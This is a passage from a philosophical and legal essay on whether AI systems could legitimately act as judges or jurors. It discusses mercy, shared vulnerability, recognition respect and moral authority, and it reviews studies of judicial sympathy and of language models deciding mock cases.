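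Being human is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the standard. The Martian would have met it if he had found against Tom because a rule required it, and a human judge who consulted only particles would fail it. Afrouzi allows that the Martian may understand every word of his ruling, and that AI systems may one day be conscious.

The standard has little to do with being a peer in any other sense either. Afrouzi says that even a tyrant's whim would meet it, although a whim usually justifies nothing. Afrouzi also denies that a judge must belong to the community, and points to colonial courts. These courts show that outsiders are able to judge, but they are an awkward example of outsiders being entitled to judge, since many of the people they judged thought the courts had no right to be there.

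The weakest part of Afrouzi's argument is its claim about all present and future AI. Afrouzi says that an AI which seems to decide a case is really predicting what humans would regard as correct. That does not describe a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Such a program is trained to win, and it often finds moves no human would have predicted. Developers can similarly train a system to reach answers that are right and not merely expected. That system might still not act for reasons, but Afrouzi would need a different argument to show it. Afrouzi also accepts that a human who applies a rule mechanically meets the standard, and it is hard to see why a program that applied the same written rule would not.

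Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support the reciprocity requirement, and the two are hard to reconcile when it comes to juries. Jurors may vote for different reasons, and they explain none of them. Afrouzi calls this the only objection that may still need an answer, and suggests that jurors might not need a legal justification because they decide questions of fact. But then an AI juror would not need one either, which Afrouzi says "may not be a terrible outcome". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would think it was, since the jury is where they most want a human being. Afrouzi also suggests treating each juror's private reasons as sufficient, or limiting the argument to trials without a jury. With that limit, the argument would rule out replacing career judges with machines, but not jurors.

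## Mercy as a reason for judges who could be judged

In December 2023, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez published a new defence of reversible judgment, in the same journal and on the same day as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply to them. They think that one purpose of reversibility is mercy, and that no machine could achieve it. Mercy means treating a wrongdoer less harshly than he deserves or than the rules call for.

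The argument from mercy rests on three claims: that judges find it easier to be merciful when they could be judged themselves, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. If all three are true, even a machine that always calculated correctly what a burglar deserves would be an inadequate judge, because it couldn't decide when to give him less.

Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a lecture in February 2026. According to *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, UConn School of Law's short account of the lecture, justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The conclusion is milder than the one from 2023. Mercy is now only "far harder to automate", which would not exclude machines in principle.

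### An iron ring and a young emperor

The 2023 article traces its idea of mercy from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had done in her essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993). Anaximander, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, wrote that things pay one another a penalty for their injustice over time. Justice of this kind restores a balance regardless of who upset it or why.

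Aristotle thought laws sometimes go wrong because they have to be general. In the *Rhetoric*, he imagines a law against striking people with iron. A man wearing an iron ring hits someone with his hand, and he is guilty under the letter of the law. A judge with *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, would decide the case as the lawmakers would have if they had foreseen it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

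Seneca wrote *On Clemency* for the emperor Nero in about AD 55. One of his definitions of clemency is a superior's leniency towards an inferior in setting a punishment. Nobody could put Nero on trial, but Seneca has him say that he watches himself as if he would have to answer to the laws. Seneca also reminds him that we have all done wrong, some seriously and some slightly.

These sources support the argument less than they seem to. Aristotle calls equity a kind of justice. The rule demanded too much punishment for the man with the ring, so leniency does not give him less than he deserves. Seneca likewise says that clemency aims at the most just result. He distinguishes it from pardon, which releases someone from deserved punishment and which he thinks a wise person does not grant. The undeserved mercy of the 2026 lecture is closer to pardon than to the clemency Seneca recommended.

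Nussbaum compares a merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's whole life and sees how he came to act badly. *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) contrasts this with the way courts treat mitigating factors. A court may take account of a hard childhood, but only from the outside, while Nussbaum's judge tries to see it as the offender does. This takes imagination, and perhaps some awareness of one's own faults, but it is not clear that the judge must also be open to judgment. Readers of *Crime and Punishment* can feel for Raskolnikov, who murders a pawnbroker, even though they could never be tried by the court that sentences him.

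### Judges with daughters

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie's *Heart Versus Head* (2015) quotes Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, who praised juries in 1788 because a man's peers "are well acquainted with his character and situation in life". If knowing defendants makes judges more merciful, peers should be merciful judges. Devlin's complaint that jurors who drove would not convict motorists also suggests that judges are more lenient when they could face the same charge. But the effect of being open to judgment is hard to test, because nearly every human judge could face a trial. Researchers have instead studied what happens when a judge has a personal connection with people like those in the case, or a reason to sympathise with them.

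*Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2015) tested whether having daughters affects how judges vote. It covered 224 judges on the United States Courts of Appeals and their votes in 990 cases about women's rights between 1996 and 2002, most of them about discrimination at work. Parents do not normally choose a child's sex, so a judge's daughters are less likely than a judge's friends to reflect the politics the judge already had. Among judges with the same number of children, those with at least one daughter voted for the woman's side in about 7 percentage points more of their cases than those with only sons. The difference was 16 points among the 21 judges with one child. Having more daughters did not increase the effect, which seemed to come mainly from Republican men.

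This is good evidence that judges' lives affect their votes, but not that they affect mercy. A judge who votes for a woman who has lost her job is ruling against her employer, not being lenient to a wrongdoer. Glynn and Sen found no effect in criminal cases, where mercy would matter most. They think the most likely explanation for the difference in fathers' votes is that fathers learn from their daughters about problems they had not faced themselves. If so, the results support the argument from understanding rather than the argument from exposure, because having a daughter does not put a man at risk of losing his own job for being pregnant.

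The figures also have some bearing on the rabbinic ban on childless judges, if compassion was its purpose. In a comparison of 46 judges with one child or none, the childless judges voted for the woman's side in about 39 per cent of cases, those with one son in 27 per cent, and those with one daughter in a little over 43 per cent. This very small sample gives no sign that becoming a parent makes a judge more sympathetic in general.

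### Sympathy for a war criminal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge received one of four versions of the case, which varied a weak precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic in ways that had no legal relevance. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character.

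American federal judges have little reason to imagine themselves on trial for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, so the possibility of being judged themselves probably does not explain their sympathy for one defendant. It also isn't clear that they showed mercy. The other defendant did worse with the same legal argument because the judges liked him less. If mercy depends on being likeable, unlikeable defendants have a reason to prefer a machine judge.

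Later results are mixed. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and estimated that irrelevant facts about the defendant again had more effect than precedent. But Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no evidence of sympathy when 61 federal judges decided a case about a car accident.

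In experiments, Wistrich and colleagues gave judges cases about illegal immigration, medical marijuana, strip searches and other subjects, and concluded that judges seem unable to put aside their feelings about the parties. Maroney replies in *Why Choose?* that these experiments show the influence of liking and disliking people, not of judicial emotion in general. The distinction matters for mercy because a judge can spare someone she finds repellent, and an experiment on mercy would need to test when judges do that.

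### Machines that ignore sympathy and machines that imitate it

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. The law students in the experiment had shown the same pattern, while the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

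*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, attributes this to the model's architecture. In an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reports in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested a better explanation: models learn law from published opinions, which contain only the official reasons for a decision. If judges leave sympathy out of their written reasons, as Spamann and Klöhn's judges did, a model trained on those reasons has little chance to learn how much sympathy matters.

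Posner doubts that following the law so strictly makes for a good judge, and has asked whether anyone would want law students on the bench. But people who think judges should ignore irrelevant facts about a defendant could count the same result in such a judge's favor.

Newer models do respond to sympathetic facts when told to act as jurors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided cases with and without a statement from the defendant expressing fear, remorse or both. For most models, the statement left between 70 and 80 per cent of verdicts unchanged. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average after the statement. Some of the simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others distrusted an emotional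 speech.

The match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more than emotion or remorse. One model, playing a mother, wrote that "as a mother" it felt deep compassion for a defendant who had feared for her baby. The model had no children and nobody could charge it with a crime, so a judge can produce a verdict that looks merciful without being open to judgment itself. Wu's models also reproduced a fault in human sympathy, since they were generally harsher towards people unlike the juror they were playing.

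Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could say that the models were only imitating people who can be judged themselves. That is plausible, but they would then be conceding that engineers can automate merciful behaviour, and the only remaining question would be whether that behaviour is mercy.

Similarity can also make human jurors harsher. Wu cites research on a "black sheep" effect, in which jurors judge someone like themselves more harshly than an outsider because he has violated values they share. A juror who grew up on the burglar's estate and never stole anything might be less lenient than the other jurors.

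### Whose punishment is it to reduce?

Even if exposure made judges more merciful, that would be a reason to prefer exposed judges only if courts should be merciful. Jeffrie Murphy, a philosopher of law, argued in 1986 that much of what people call mercy is ordinary justice. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a man who stole out of desperation may be giving him what he deserves. A creditor can forgive a debt because the money is owed to her, but a judge has a duty to other people to impose the just sentence, so she isn't free to go below it. In a passage that Gray quotes, Murphy called mercy of this kind a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality".

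The legal scholar Dan Markel made a similar case in *Against Mercy* (2004). Gray illustrates the dispute with a woman convicted of premeditated murder. The law requires fifty years in prison, but her lawyer asks for less because she once won a medal for bravery in the army. On Markel's view, a reduction would override the voters whose representatives made the law, treat her better than other murderers, imply that heroes have a partial licence to kill, and lower the standing of her victim. Markel also says that mercy would undermine "a basic norm of reciprocity", so the idea behind judgment by peers can count against mercy as well as for it. If the burglar and the jurors live under the same law on the same terms, each of them can object when someone else gets a lighter sentence than the law requires.

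Duff defends mercy with an example that Gray adapts. Fred discovers that George, his old friend and business partner, has been stealing from their company. He goes to confront George and finds him in tears because George's husband has just died. Duff thinks it would be "grotesque" for Fred to carry on with his complaint as if nothing had happened, and that Fred may have good reason to drop it for ever. Yet in a criminal court George's grief would be legally irrelevant. Duff concludes that officials should not always think only as officials.

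The example shows that compassion can outweigh a justified complaint, but it does not fully answer Murphy. Fred can let the matter go because he is one of the people George stole from. A judge who let the burglar off because his wife had died would be giving up complaints that belong to the householder and the public. If Kant was right that a jury acts for the people, it may have a better claim than a judge to do this. The people could then show mercy on their own behalf through the jury, but that would not settle what the householder is owed.

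Another reply is to define mercy differently. Kristen Bell (2023), in *Critical Mercy in Criminal Law*, separates "beneficent mercy", which compassionately spares someone harsh treatment she deserves, from "critical mercy", which treats someone justly when unjust rules call for harsher treatment. Bell takes the second idea from Seneca. Suppose Parliament required at least ten years for every burglary, even one by a hungry teenager who took a loaf from a kitchen. A judge who imposed less would be correcting a fault in the law. Bell argues that the values behind the rule of law support giving judges this power, within certain limits.

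Critical mercy avoids most of Markel's objections, because the offender gets no less than he deserves. But it is poor support for the view that nobody can automate mercy. A judge who shows it is trying to get the sentence right, and if a machine could accurately determine that ten years was too much for the loaf, Parliament could authorise it to impose less. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez therefore face a dilemma, because the mercy that is easiest to defend in a court is also the easiest to automate, while undeserved mercy, which may be harder to automate, is the kind that Murphy and Markel think courts should not show.

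Gray takes neither side and uses the work of the sociologist Émile Durkheim to explain the dispute. In small traditional societies, people knew one another and judged an offender in light of his whole life. As societies grew, strangers had to judge strangers by general rules, and Gray sees mercy as an attempt to restore what the rules leave out. On this account, a modern jury lacks the acquaintance with the accused that Patrick Henry had in mind, and strangers do not gain it by being liable to prosecution for the same crime.

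### Leniency by lottery

The 2026 lecture describes mercy as undeserved and not fully explained by legal rules. Mercy also seems to require that someone considered the person's situation and spared him because of it. Suppose the AI judge in the burglar's court halves one in fifty sentences at random, and his two years become one. He did nothing to deserve this, and no fact about his case explains it, but he would probably feel lucky rather than forgiven. A human judge who drew his name from a hat would not have been merciful either, so the lack of mercy here doesn't depend on the judge being a machine.

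Posner also used the image of chance in his lecture. For a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Having someone to argue with is a matter of accountability, and that reason would apply just as much to a coin toss that sent the burglar to prison.

Suppose instead that the machine takes six months off the burglar's sentence when it finds his remorse genuine. Its leniency now responds to something about him. A critic could say that it is only applying a rule that entitles him to the reduction. A human judge who reduces his sentence for remorse is also following a rule, because English sentencing guidelines list remorse as a mitigating factor. To show undeserved mercy, either judge would have to go further than the guidelines do.

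A machine may be able to go further, because something can be automated even if it can't be reduced to rules. The argument that mercy lies beyond rules would work well against D'Amato's computer, which applied a fixed formula. But modern language models learn from examples, and nobody can write out all their behaviour as a list of rules. Wu asked for jurors with certain backgrounds and views, but gave no rule for how many points to take off for a mother's fear.

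The argument is stronger if mercy depends on motive. If mercy requires compassion, a machine that feels nothing cannot be merciful, however gentle its sentences. Seneca would have disagreed that mercy requires compassion, since he considered pity a weakness and thought a wise ruler would be lenient with a calm mind. He also defined clemency as self-restraint by someone who has the power to take revenge, and a machine that never wants revenge has nothing to restrain. But most judges presumably do not want revenge on a man who burgled a stranger either, and people still call them merciful when they spare him.

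If only humans can be merciful, the need for mercy is a reason to keep people in the legal system, but they need not be the judges. If a panel of citizens heard the burglar before an AI judge's verdict became final, the panel could also be allowed to reduce his sentence, but never to increase it. Many American states already have boards that consider pardons after a court has finished with a case.

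### The king's pardon

If machines cannot be merciful because they do not feel compassion, then mercy depends on compassion, not on whether the judge could also be judged. A human judge with complete immunity from prosecution could still be merciful.

Monarchs were immune from trial and were famous for pardons. Until 1837, the English monarch met with ministers to decide which of the prisoners condemned at the Old Bailey would hang. Burglary could still carry the death penalty then. George IV sometimes quarrelled with his home secretary, Robert Peel, because the king wanted to spare people whom Peel would have hanged. The king was unlikely ever to commit burglary and could not have been tried for it, but a burglar whose life he saved had surely received mercy.

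Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say only that reversibility facilitates mercy, so one lenient king does not refute them. They could add that mercy from a king makes its recipient dependent in a way that mercy from a juror does not. A pardoned burglar depended on the king's goodwill, like the slave with a kind master in Pettit's example, and the king would never depend on his. A juror who argues for convicting him of a lesser offence is sparing someone who might one day sit on a jury in her own case, so he can accept her mercy without becoming her inferior. This is a good reason to want mercy from equals, but it concerns what makes mercy acceptable to the recipient, not what makes it possible. It also does not count against a machine with no will of its own, which would not make him its inferior either.

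In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia connects the king's mercy with his own position in another way. She says that mercy suits a monarch better than his crown, then reminds Shylock that strict justice would save nobody, which is why people pray for mercy themselves. On her view, a king should be merciful because he too will need mercy, though from God and not from the burglar. In Matthew's warning about judging, too, the person who receives mercy is not the one who will later grant it. Portia's argument therefore requires that the king could need mercy from someone, but not that anyone could put him on trial. It would not apply to a machine that could neither do wrong nor suffer, because such a machine would never need mercy.

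## Shared vulnerability and recognition as conditions of judging

Some philosophers think a machine's inability to suffer is in itself a reason it should not judge people. Their arguments concern how judging affects the judge, such as whether a burglar's anger could hurt her and whether sending him to prison would weigh on her. These arguments do not depend on democracy or on how the machine would use its power.

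### Why knowledge and control are not the problem

Much writing about harm caused by AI starts from what Andreas Matthias called in 2004 the "responsibility gap". When a system learns for itself, its makers and users may be unable to foresee or prevent a particular harm. It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

The philosophers Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call knowledge and control a red herring, because people lack them too. Psychologists have found that hidden biases, hunger and tiredness affect people's choices without their noticing, although researchers dispute some of these findings. People also give reasons for their actions that are not the real ones. A juror may sincerely say that she believed the pawnbroker because he was exact about dates, when she really believed him because he reminded her of an uncle, but people would still hold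 her responsible for her vote.

To explain why people are still responsible, Vallor and Vierkant draw on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who treat responsible agency as something people develop in one another. It is a skill that needs constant practice, like mountain biking, rather than a trait like lactose intolerance. Other people's resentment, and the shame or remorse it causes, teach a person to notice what she overlooked. Such reactive attitudes can therefore be useful even when she could not have known better at the time. A doctor who misses a diagnosis and cannot say why may consult colleagues more often after seeing how betrayed her patient feels.

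Holding someone responsible works only if that person can feel the force of other people's reactions. Vallor and Vierkant use the term "vulnerability gap" for the imbalance when people are exposed to a system that is not exposed to them in return. In their example, an autonomous system misdiagnoses a patient, who ends up permanently disabled. The system feels nothing, and although a team of engineers, data scientists and medical staff monitors its results, none of them has met the patient and it isn't clear which of them should face him.

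Vallor and Vierkant then change the example so that a single medic invented, built and runs the system. The medic may know as little as the team did about why the system made its mistake, but is plainly the one who must answer for it. The two cases differ in the medic's relationship with the patient, not in what anyone knew or controlled.

### The gap in a courtroom

The burglar depends on his judge much as a patient depends on a doctor. Even an accurate court can be deceived, and if the fingerprints turned out to have been planted, he would want somebody to face him.

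A person convicted by a jury may never be able to tell any of the jurors what the verdict did to him. Twelve people share the decision, they vote in secret, and English law generally forbids them to reveal what they said in the jury room. Vallor and Vierkant accept that this vulnerability gap is not unique to AI, since corporations and bureaucracies have it too. Juries seem to have a version of it that protects jurors from pressure and revenge. If the gap disqualified a judge, it would count against the jury, the institution that best represents judgment by peers. One reply is that the jurors sat in a room with the defendant for days and could feel remorse on reading that he was innocent. The gap is therefore narrower with a jury than with a machine, but it does not disappear.

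If people's reactions matter only because they improve future decisions, an AI judge that is already accurate needs them less. But Vallor and Vierkant argue that moral exchanges between people who can hurt each other also build trust and help people understand who they are. Such an exchange need not be with whoever decided the case, though. A named official could be responsible for the machine, attend the hearing and have to meet anyone it wrongly convicted.

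According to *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), someone who confides in an AI companion makes herself vulnerable, but the company that controls how the companion treats her is outside the conversation and does not answer to her within it. A burglar judged by a court's machine would be in a similar position if the people who set it up never had to see him. Weir-McAndrew's doctoral project, *The Vulnerability Gap*, uses the term "technomoral alienation" for people's estrangement from the human origins of technological harm.

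The argument from the vulnerability gap therefore supports requiring courts to include someone the burglar can confront, but it does not show that this person must also be the judge.

### Bearing the moral weight

The vulnerability gap matters most when something has gone wrong, whereas Susienka is concerned with correct decisions. In Susienka's view, a judge's role gives her duties to the people in her courtroom, as a doctor's role does to patients. One of these duties is to bear the moral weight of the decision. She must endorse the judgment of this particular person as her own, knowing how it will affect his life. A judge who only reports a machine's decision has not done this, even if she would have decided the same way.

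Susienka argues that without this the burglar does not receive recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to anyone simply because they are a person. In 1977 Darwall distinguished it from the esteem that people earn by their merits. The burglar may have lost people's esteem, but they still owe him recognition respect. For Darwall, this means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. A machine might be able to do that. Susienka, who writes that a decision like this "ought not leave us cold", also requires the judge to see the burglar as a moral equal and confront the consequences of her choice for him.

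In reply to the objection that AI systems are agents too, Susienka accepts that many of them pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but argues that taking moral responsibility also requires self-consciousness, emotions, a body like ours, and a share in the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion, all of which they lack. Susienka adds that even a machine that could take moral responsibility would lack the obligations people have to one another, so we would still have to ask whether we should hand judging over to it.

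With the added point, the complaint is no longer about what the machine can take to heart. The point is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge's duties come from her role. A human judge has usually never met the defendant, and her duties to him come from her appointment. If a machine could understand and accept such duties, an appointment might give them to it too. Susienka would need to say that the duties depend on an earlier relationship between citizens or between human beings, which would again base the objection on membership.

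Another objection is that a machine that judged everyone would treat everyone as equals. Susienka answers that it would treat everyone the same but recognise nobody. This is a good answer, because equal treatment can still be impersonal. If a school's teachers never learned any pupil's name, they would treat all the pupils alike, but the pupils would still have something to complain about. The burglar's barrister may know him well, but the burglar could reasonably want recognition from whoever decides what happens to him.

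Susienka also concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment in their country's courts might prefer an AI judge, and would not prevent people from having one. American defendants can often give up their right to a jury and have a judge decide the case alone. If the burglar can give up a human judge in the same way, then having one is his right, and a machine could legitimately condemn him if he chose it. The reciprocity requirement rules this out, because it limits who may judge at all. Susienka's argument therefore fails to show that reciprocity is a condition of standing to judge, but it is still a strong reason to offer a human judge to every defendant who wants one.

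### Beings of the same constitution

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini reach a stricter conclusion, starting from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that people who hold others to a duty must accept its authority over themselves. For example, a person who appeals to French law to make someone do something assumes that French law binds them both.

Brand and Nannini argue that two beings can share moral duties only if they can imagine changing places, which requires the same basic constitution. Machines do not worry about dying or feel insecure, and Brand and Nannini think such worries shape how people reason about what to do. They conclude that no machine, however advanced, could share moral duties with humans.

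Different kinds of beings can be under the same law. Brand and Nannini say at one point that any rational being would be committed to the moral law in either role, but they later identify the shared quality as being human. A wise alien would be rational without being human, and they give no reason why it could not imagine being in the burglar's place.

It is also unclear how alike the judge and the accused have to be. In English law, a mother commits infanticide if she kills her baby while the balance of her mind is disturbed, for example because she has not recovered from giving birth. Male judges have tried many such cases, although they will never give birth. If being human makes them similar enough to her, then even a bodily difference that is central to her defence does not matter. Brand and Nannini would have to explain why the differences between humans and machines matter when this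 one does not.

They consider children and animals, who do not fit Korsgaard's model of reciprocal duties either, but reply that these exceptions do not extend to AI because it always takes the place of a fully rational adult, such as a bank employee or a lawyer. That is a fair reason to expect more of an AI judge than of a child, but it depends on the judge's job, not on what the judge is made of. The argument from constitution fails, leaving the idea that both sides must be able to share reasons, which does not by itself exclude every machine.

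### The life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks Adam is being shallow, although using an app to work out mortgage interest would not be shallow. Anyone could calculate the interest, but the decision about his father is Adam's, and so is any remorse he feels later.

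Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. The same sentence can be profound when an admirable person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. People with moral authority "stand behind" their words, which others can partly see in their faces and hear in their voices. A machine has no life that could show whether it understands what is at stake. Nobody could tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither. Sparrow limits this conclusion to the foreseeable future but struggles to imagine it changing.

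In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument from moral advice to all assertions. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that she should leave, does not really mean what she says. They argue that because nobody can hold a machine responsible, its outputs justify beliefs or actions only if a person accepts responsibility for them. On this view, the word "guilty" on a court's screen would be more like a thermometer reading than a juror's verdict.

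In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) replies that someone might rightly take a moral message on a tea towel seriously without knowing who put it there. Gogoshin also changes Adam's story. Adam cannot decide what to do, so he consults Hal, an AI that has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Hal tells him what fits Adam's own values and his father's. This Adam seems much less shallow, and he still makes the decision himself. Gogoshin also suggests that a being might recognise what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse.

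The tea towel example does not help the case for an AI judge much, because a tea towel might persuade the burglar that stealing is wrong but would not have condemned him. Sparrow's argument doesn't fit courts very well either, because a verdict is not advice. An eighteen-year-old juror who has hardly left home has the same vote as a retired nurse who has seen much suffering, and nobody checks whether either is wise. Their authority comes from the office they hold. A judge's life may matter more when she speaks to the burglar at sentencing, since he may listen only if she seems to mean what she says. Moral authority is therefore one reason to have human judges, but a verdict can be legitimate without it.

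### Judges with little to fear

Human judges differ in how vulnerable they are. A judge with a secure job, family money and a house on a quiet street has much less to fear than a burglar from a neglected estate.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper about AI that imitates people, offers a way to answer this objection. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human and includes illness, injury, death and dependence on care. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, discrimination or bereavement. The judge may share little of the burglar's situational vulnerability, but she shares all of the inherent kind, while a machine shares neither. A defender could therefore require only inherent vulnerability, which every human judge has.

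Knowing that she will die does not tell a judge what it is like for a boy to move house four times in six years. Illness or grief might help her begin to understand, but a poor childhood would help more, and many judges did not have one. A requirement of shared vulnerability that every human judge can meet therefore does little to make them fit to judge this man, and a stricter one would exclude many of them. Shared vulnerability is a good reason to want some judges who have had hard lives, but it does not work as a requirement for judging.

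### A weekend in prison

In September 2022, several dozen Belgian judges and prosecutors volunteered to spend a weekend in a new prison in Brussels before any prisoners arrived. They knew they could go home afterwards, so they cannot have learned what it is like to face ten years there. But they probably learned something about locked doors and prison food that they had not learned from being liable to prosecution all their lives.

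A judge can therefore understand prison without being at risk of it. One with complete immunity from prosecution could have spent the same weekend in the cells and learned just as much.

According to the Jotwell review, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue partly that a robot cannot experience punishment as a human would. A machine that could not feel confined would have to rely entirely on what prisoners have said and written to understand imprisonment. Most judges rely on such accounts too, but they can also draw on times when they were lonely, ashamed or unable to leave somewhere. This is a reason to prefer a human judge, especially for deciding how long a sentence should be. But such experience is not a requirement for judging, because nobody thinks a sentence is invalid if the judge had a poor idea of what prison is like.

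### The unfeeling judge

Many people have thought that the best judge would feel nothing, a standard that a machine without feelings would meet. *Judges and Their Emotions* (Maroney, 2013) traces this ideal to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 wanted judges "divested of all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". At her confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court in 2009, Sonia Sotomayor said that judges "don't apply feelings to facts".

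Maroney thinks the ideal of the emotionless judge is a mistake, because emotions draw attention to what matters, and practical reasoning and moral judgment seem to depend on them. Judges should therefore learn to manage their emotions instead of trying to have none. But these are reasons to think feeling helps people judge well. If a machine without feelings is as accurate as a jury, it judges well in some other way.

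An unfeeling human judge is a harder test for Susienka's argument, because the argument does not depend on accuracy. Suppose a judge has sentenced burglars for twenty-five years and no longer feels anything when she sends them to prison. She listens politely and follows the guidelines, and the appeal court never finds fault with her. No court would overturn a sentence just because the judge felt nothing. Susienka could say that the judge is failing in her duty, and that a friend could tell her so and she might change, whereas nobody could say this to a machine that was never able to feel anything.

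However, some people cannot change in this way either. *All AIs are Psychopaths* (Nerantzi, 2025) compares AI systems with "successful" psychopaths, who are rational and strategic but lack empathy and remorse. The causes are different, since psychopaths can feel pain and other emotions, while there is no good evidence that AI systems feel anything. But if a defendant needs a judge with moral feeling, neither qualifies. If a respected judge turned out to be such a psychopath, people might well want him removed, but they would be much less likely to say that the thousands of people he had sentenced had all received illegitimate verdicts.

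This suggests that people want a judge to take a case to heart, but that doing so isn't what makes a verdict legitimate. Susienka could consistently insist that it is a requirement and that the defendants judged by the psychopath never had a proper judge. But that rule would exclude some humans as judges and admit any machine that had the right feelings.

### The human who only signs

According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), AI has not replaced human judges in any country. Estonia's justice ministry denied news reports that it was developing a "robot judge". More likely, a machine will recommend a decision and a human judge will sign it.

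Susienka doubts that a signature is enough, because people who supervise a machine are under pressure to agree with it. Susienka quotes a 2019 report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that these supervisors could become "moral crumple zones". They would absorb the blame when something goes wrong, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, although they only partly control the system.

Vallor and Vierkant give the example of an airline desk agent. A computer has rebooked a stranded passenger, and the agent can do little except read out what is on the screen. The passenger is angry but knows that it would be unfair to blame the agent. The agent suffers a moral injury too, because they can't help someone who needs it. A judge who read out a machine's verdict and had no power to change it would be in much the same position.

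Judges do not seem to be in that position yet. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. One of the judges Village Magazine interviewed about AI lets an assistant do research but goes back to the documents himself or herself and writes every word of each judgment. But judges can disagree with a risk score more easily than with a machine that everyone knows is better at reaching verdicts. Tamez and Symons also warn that the dignity of a judge's office can diminish, unlike the judge's dignity as a human being.

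Brand and Nannini think a judge can make a machine's verdict her own only if she knows the machine's reasons and adopts them. If the only reason she can give is that "the AI said so", she is acting as its instrument. Vallor and Vierkant's example of the lone medic suggests otherwise, because the medic has to answer for the diagnosis without being able to explain it. Perhaps a judge who chose to rely on a machine and told the burglar the verdict herself would be answerable to him in the same way, but he could still complain that she had not told him why.

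In an English murder trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. If it convicts an adult, the law requires a life sentence, and the judge chooses only the minimum time he must serve. She may still tell him to his face what he did, and lie awake afterwards, so it seems possible to bear some of the weight of a decision one did not make. But if she thinks a life sentence is unjust in his case, she cannot endorse it, and her position is closer to the airline agent's.

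A machine could therefore reach the verdict and a human could still bear its weight, provided that she knew enough about the reasons to agree with them and could refuse to sign if she didn't. The objection about signatures doesn't defeat Susienka's argument, which counts against signing a verdict unread as much as against a machine acting alone. A judge who signs verdicts without reading them bears no more of their weight than the machine does, even though she is mortal and could go to prison herself.

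## Whether an AI could qualify as a fellow member

The University of North Carolina (UNC) School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial held at the university on 24 October 2025. The three jurors were the AI systems ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and no human had to sign the verdict. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old at a school where one pupil in ten was Black. Another Black student had demanded money from a white 15-year-old, who testified that he would have had a chance to run if Justus had not been standing behind him with a "menacing" stare. Justus testified that he had not moved towards the boy and knew nothing about the robbery.

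The models received the testimony as text and deliberated over several rounds. At first ChatGPT favoured conviction, Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was "torn". After the discussion ChatGPT changed its position, and all three voted not guilty because the prosecution had proved little more than that Justus was present. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the trial, had based it on a real case in which he defended a teenager. The real judge convicted quickly, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

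The models may have avoided a prejudice that influenced the judge, or they may have missed something obvious in the courtroom. We can't tell which from one staged trial. The models read a transcript of students acting, whereas the judge watched real witnesses, and nobody has independently established whether the real teenager was guilty. UNC School of Law contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but the only conviction it reports is one judge's. A human jury hearing the same students would have been a better comparison.

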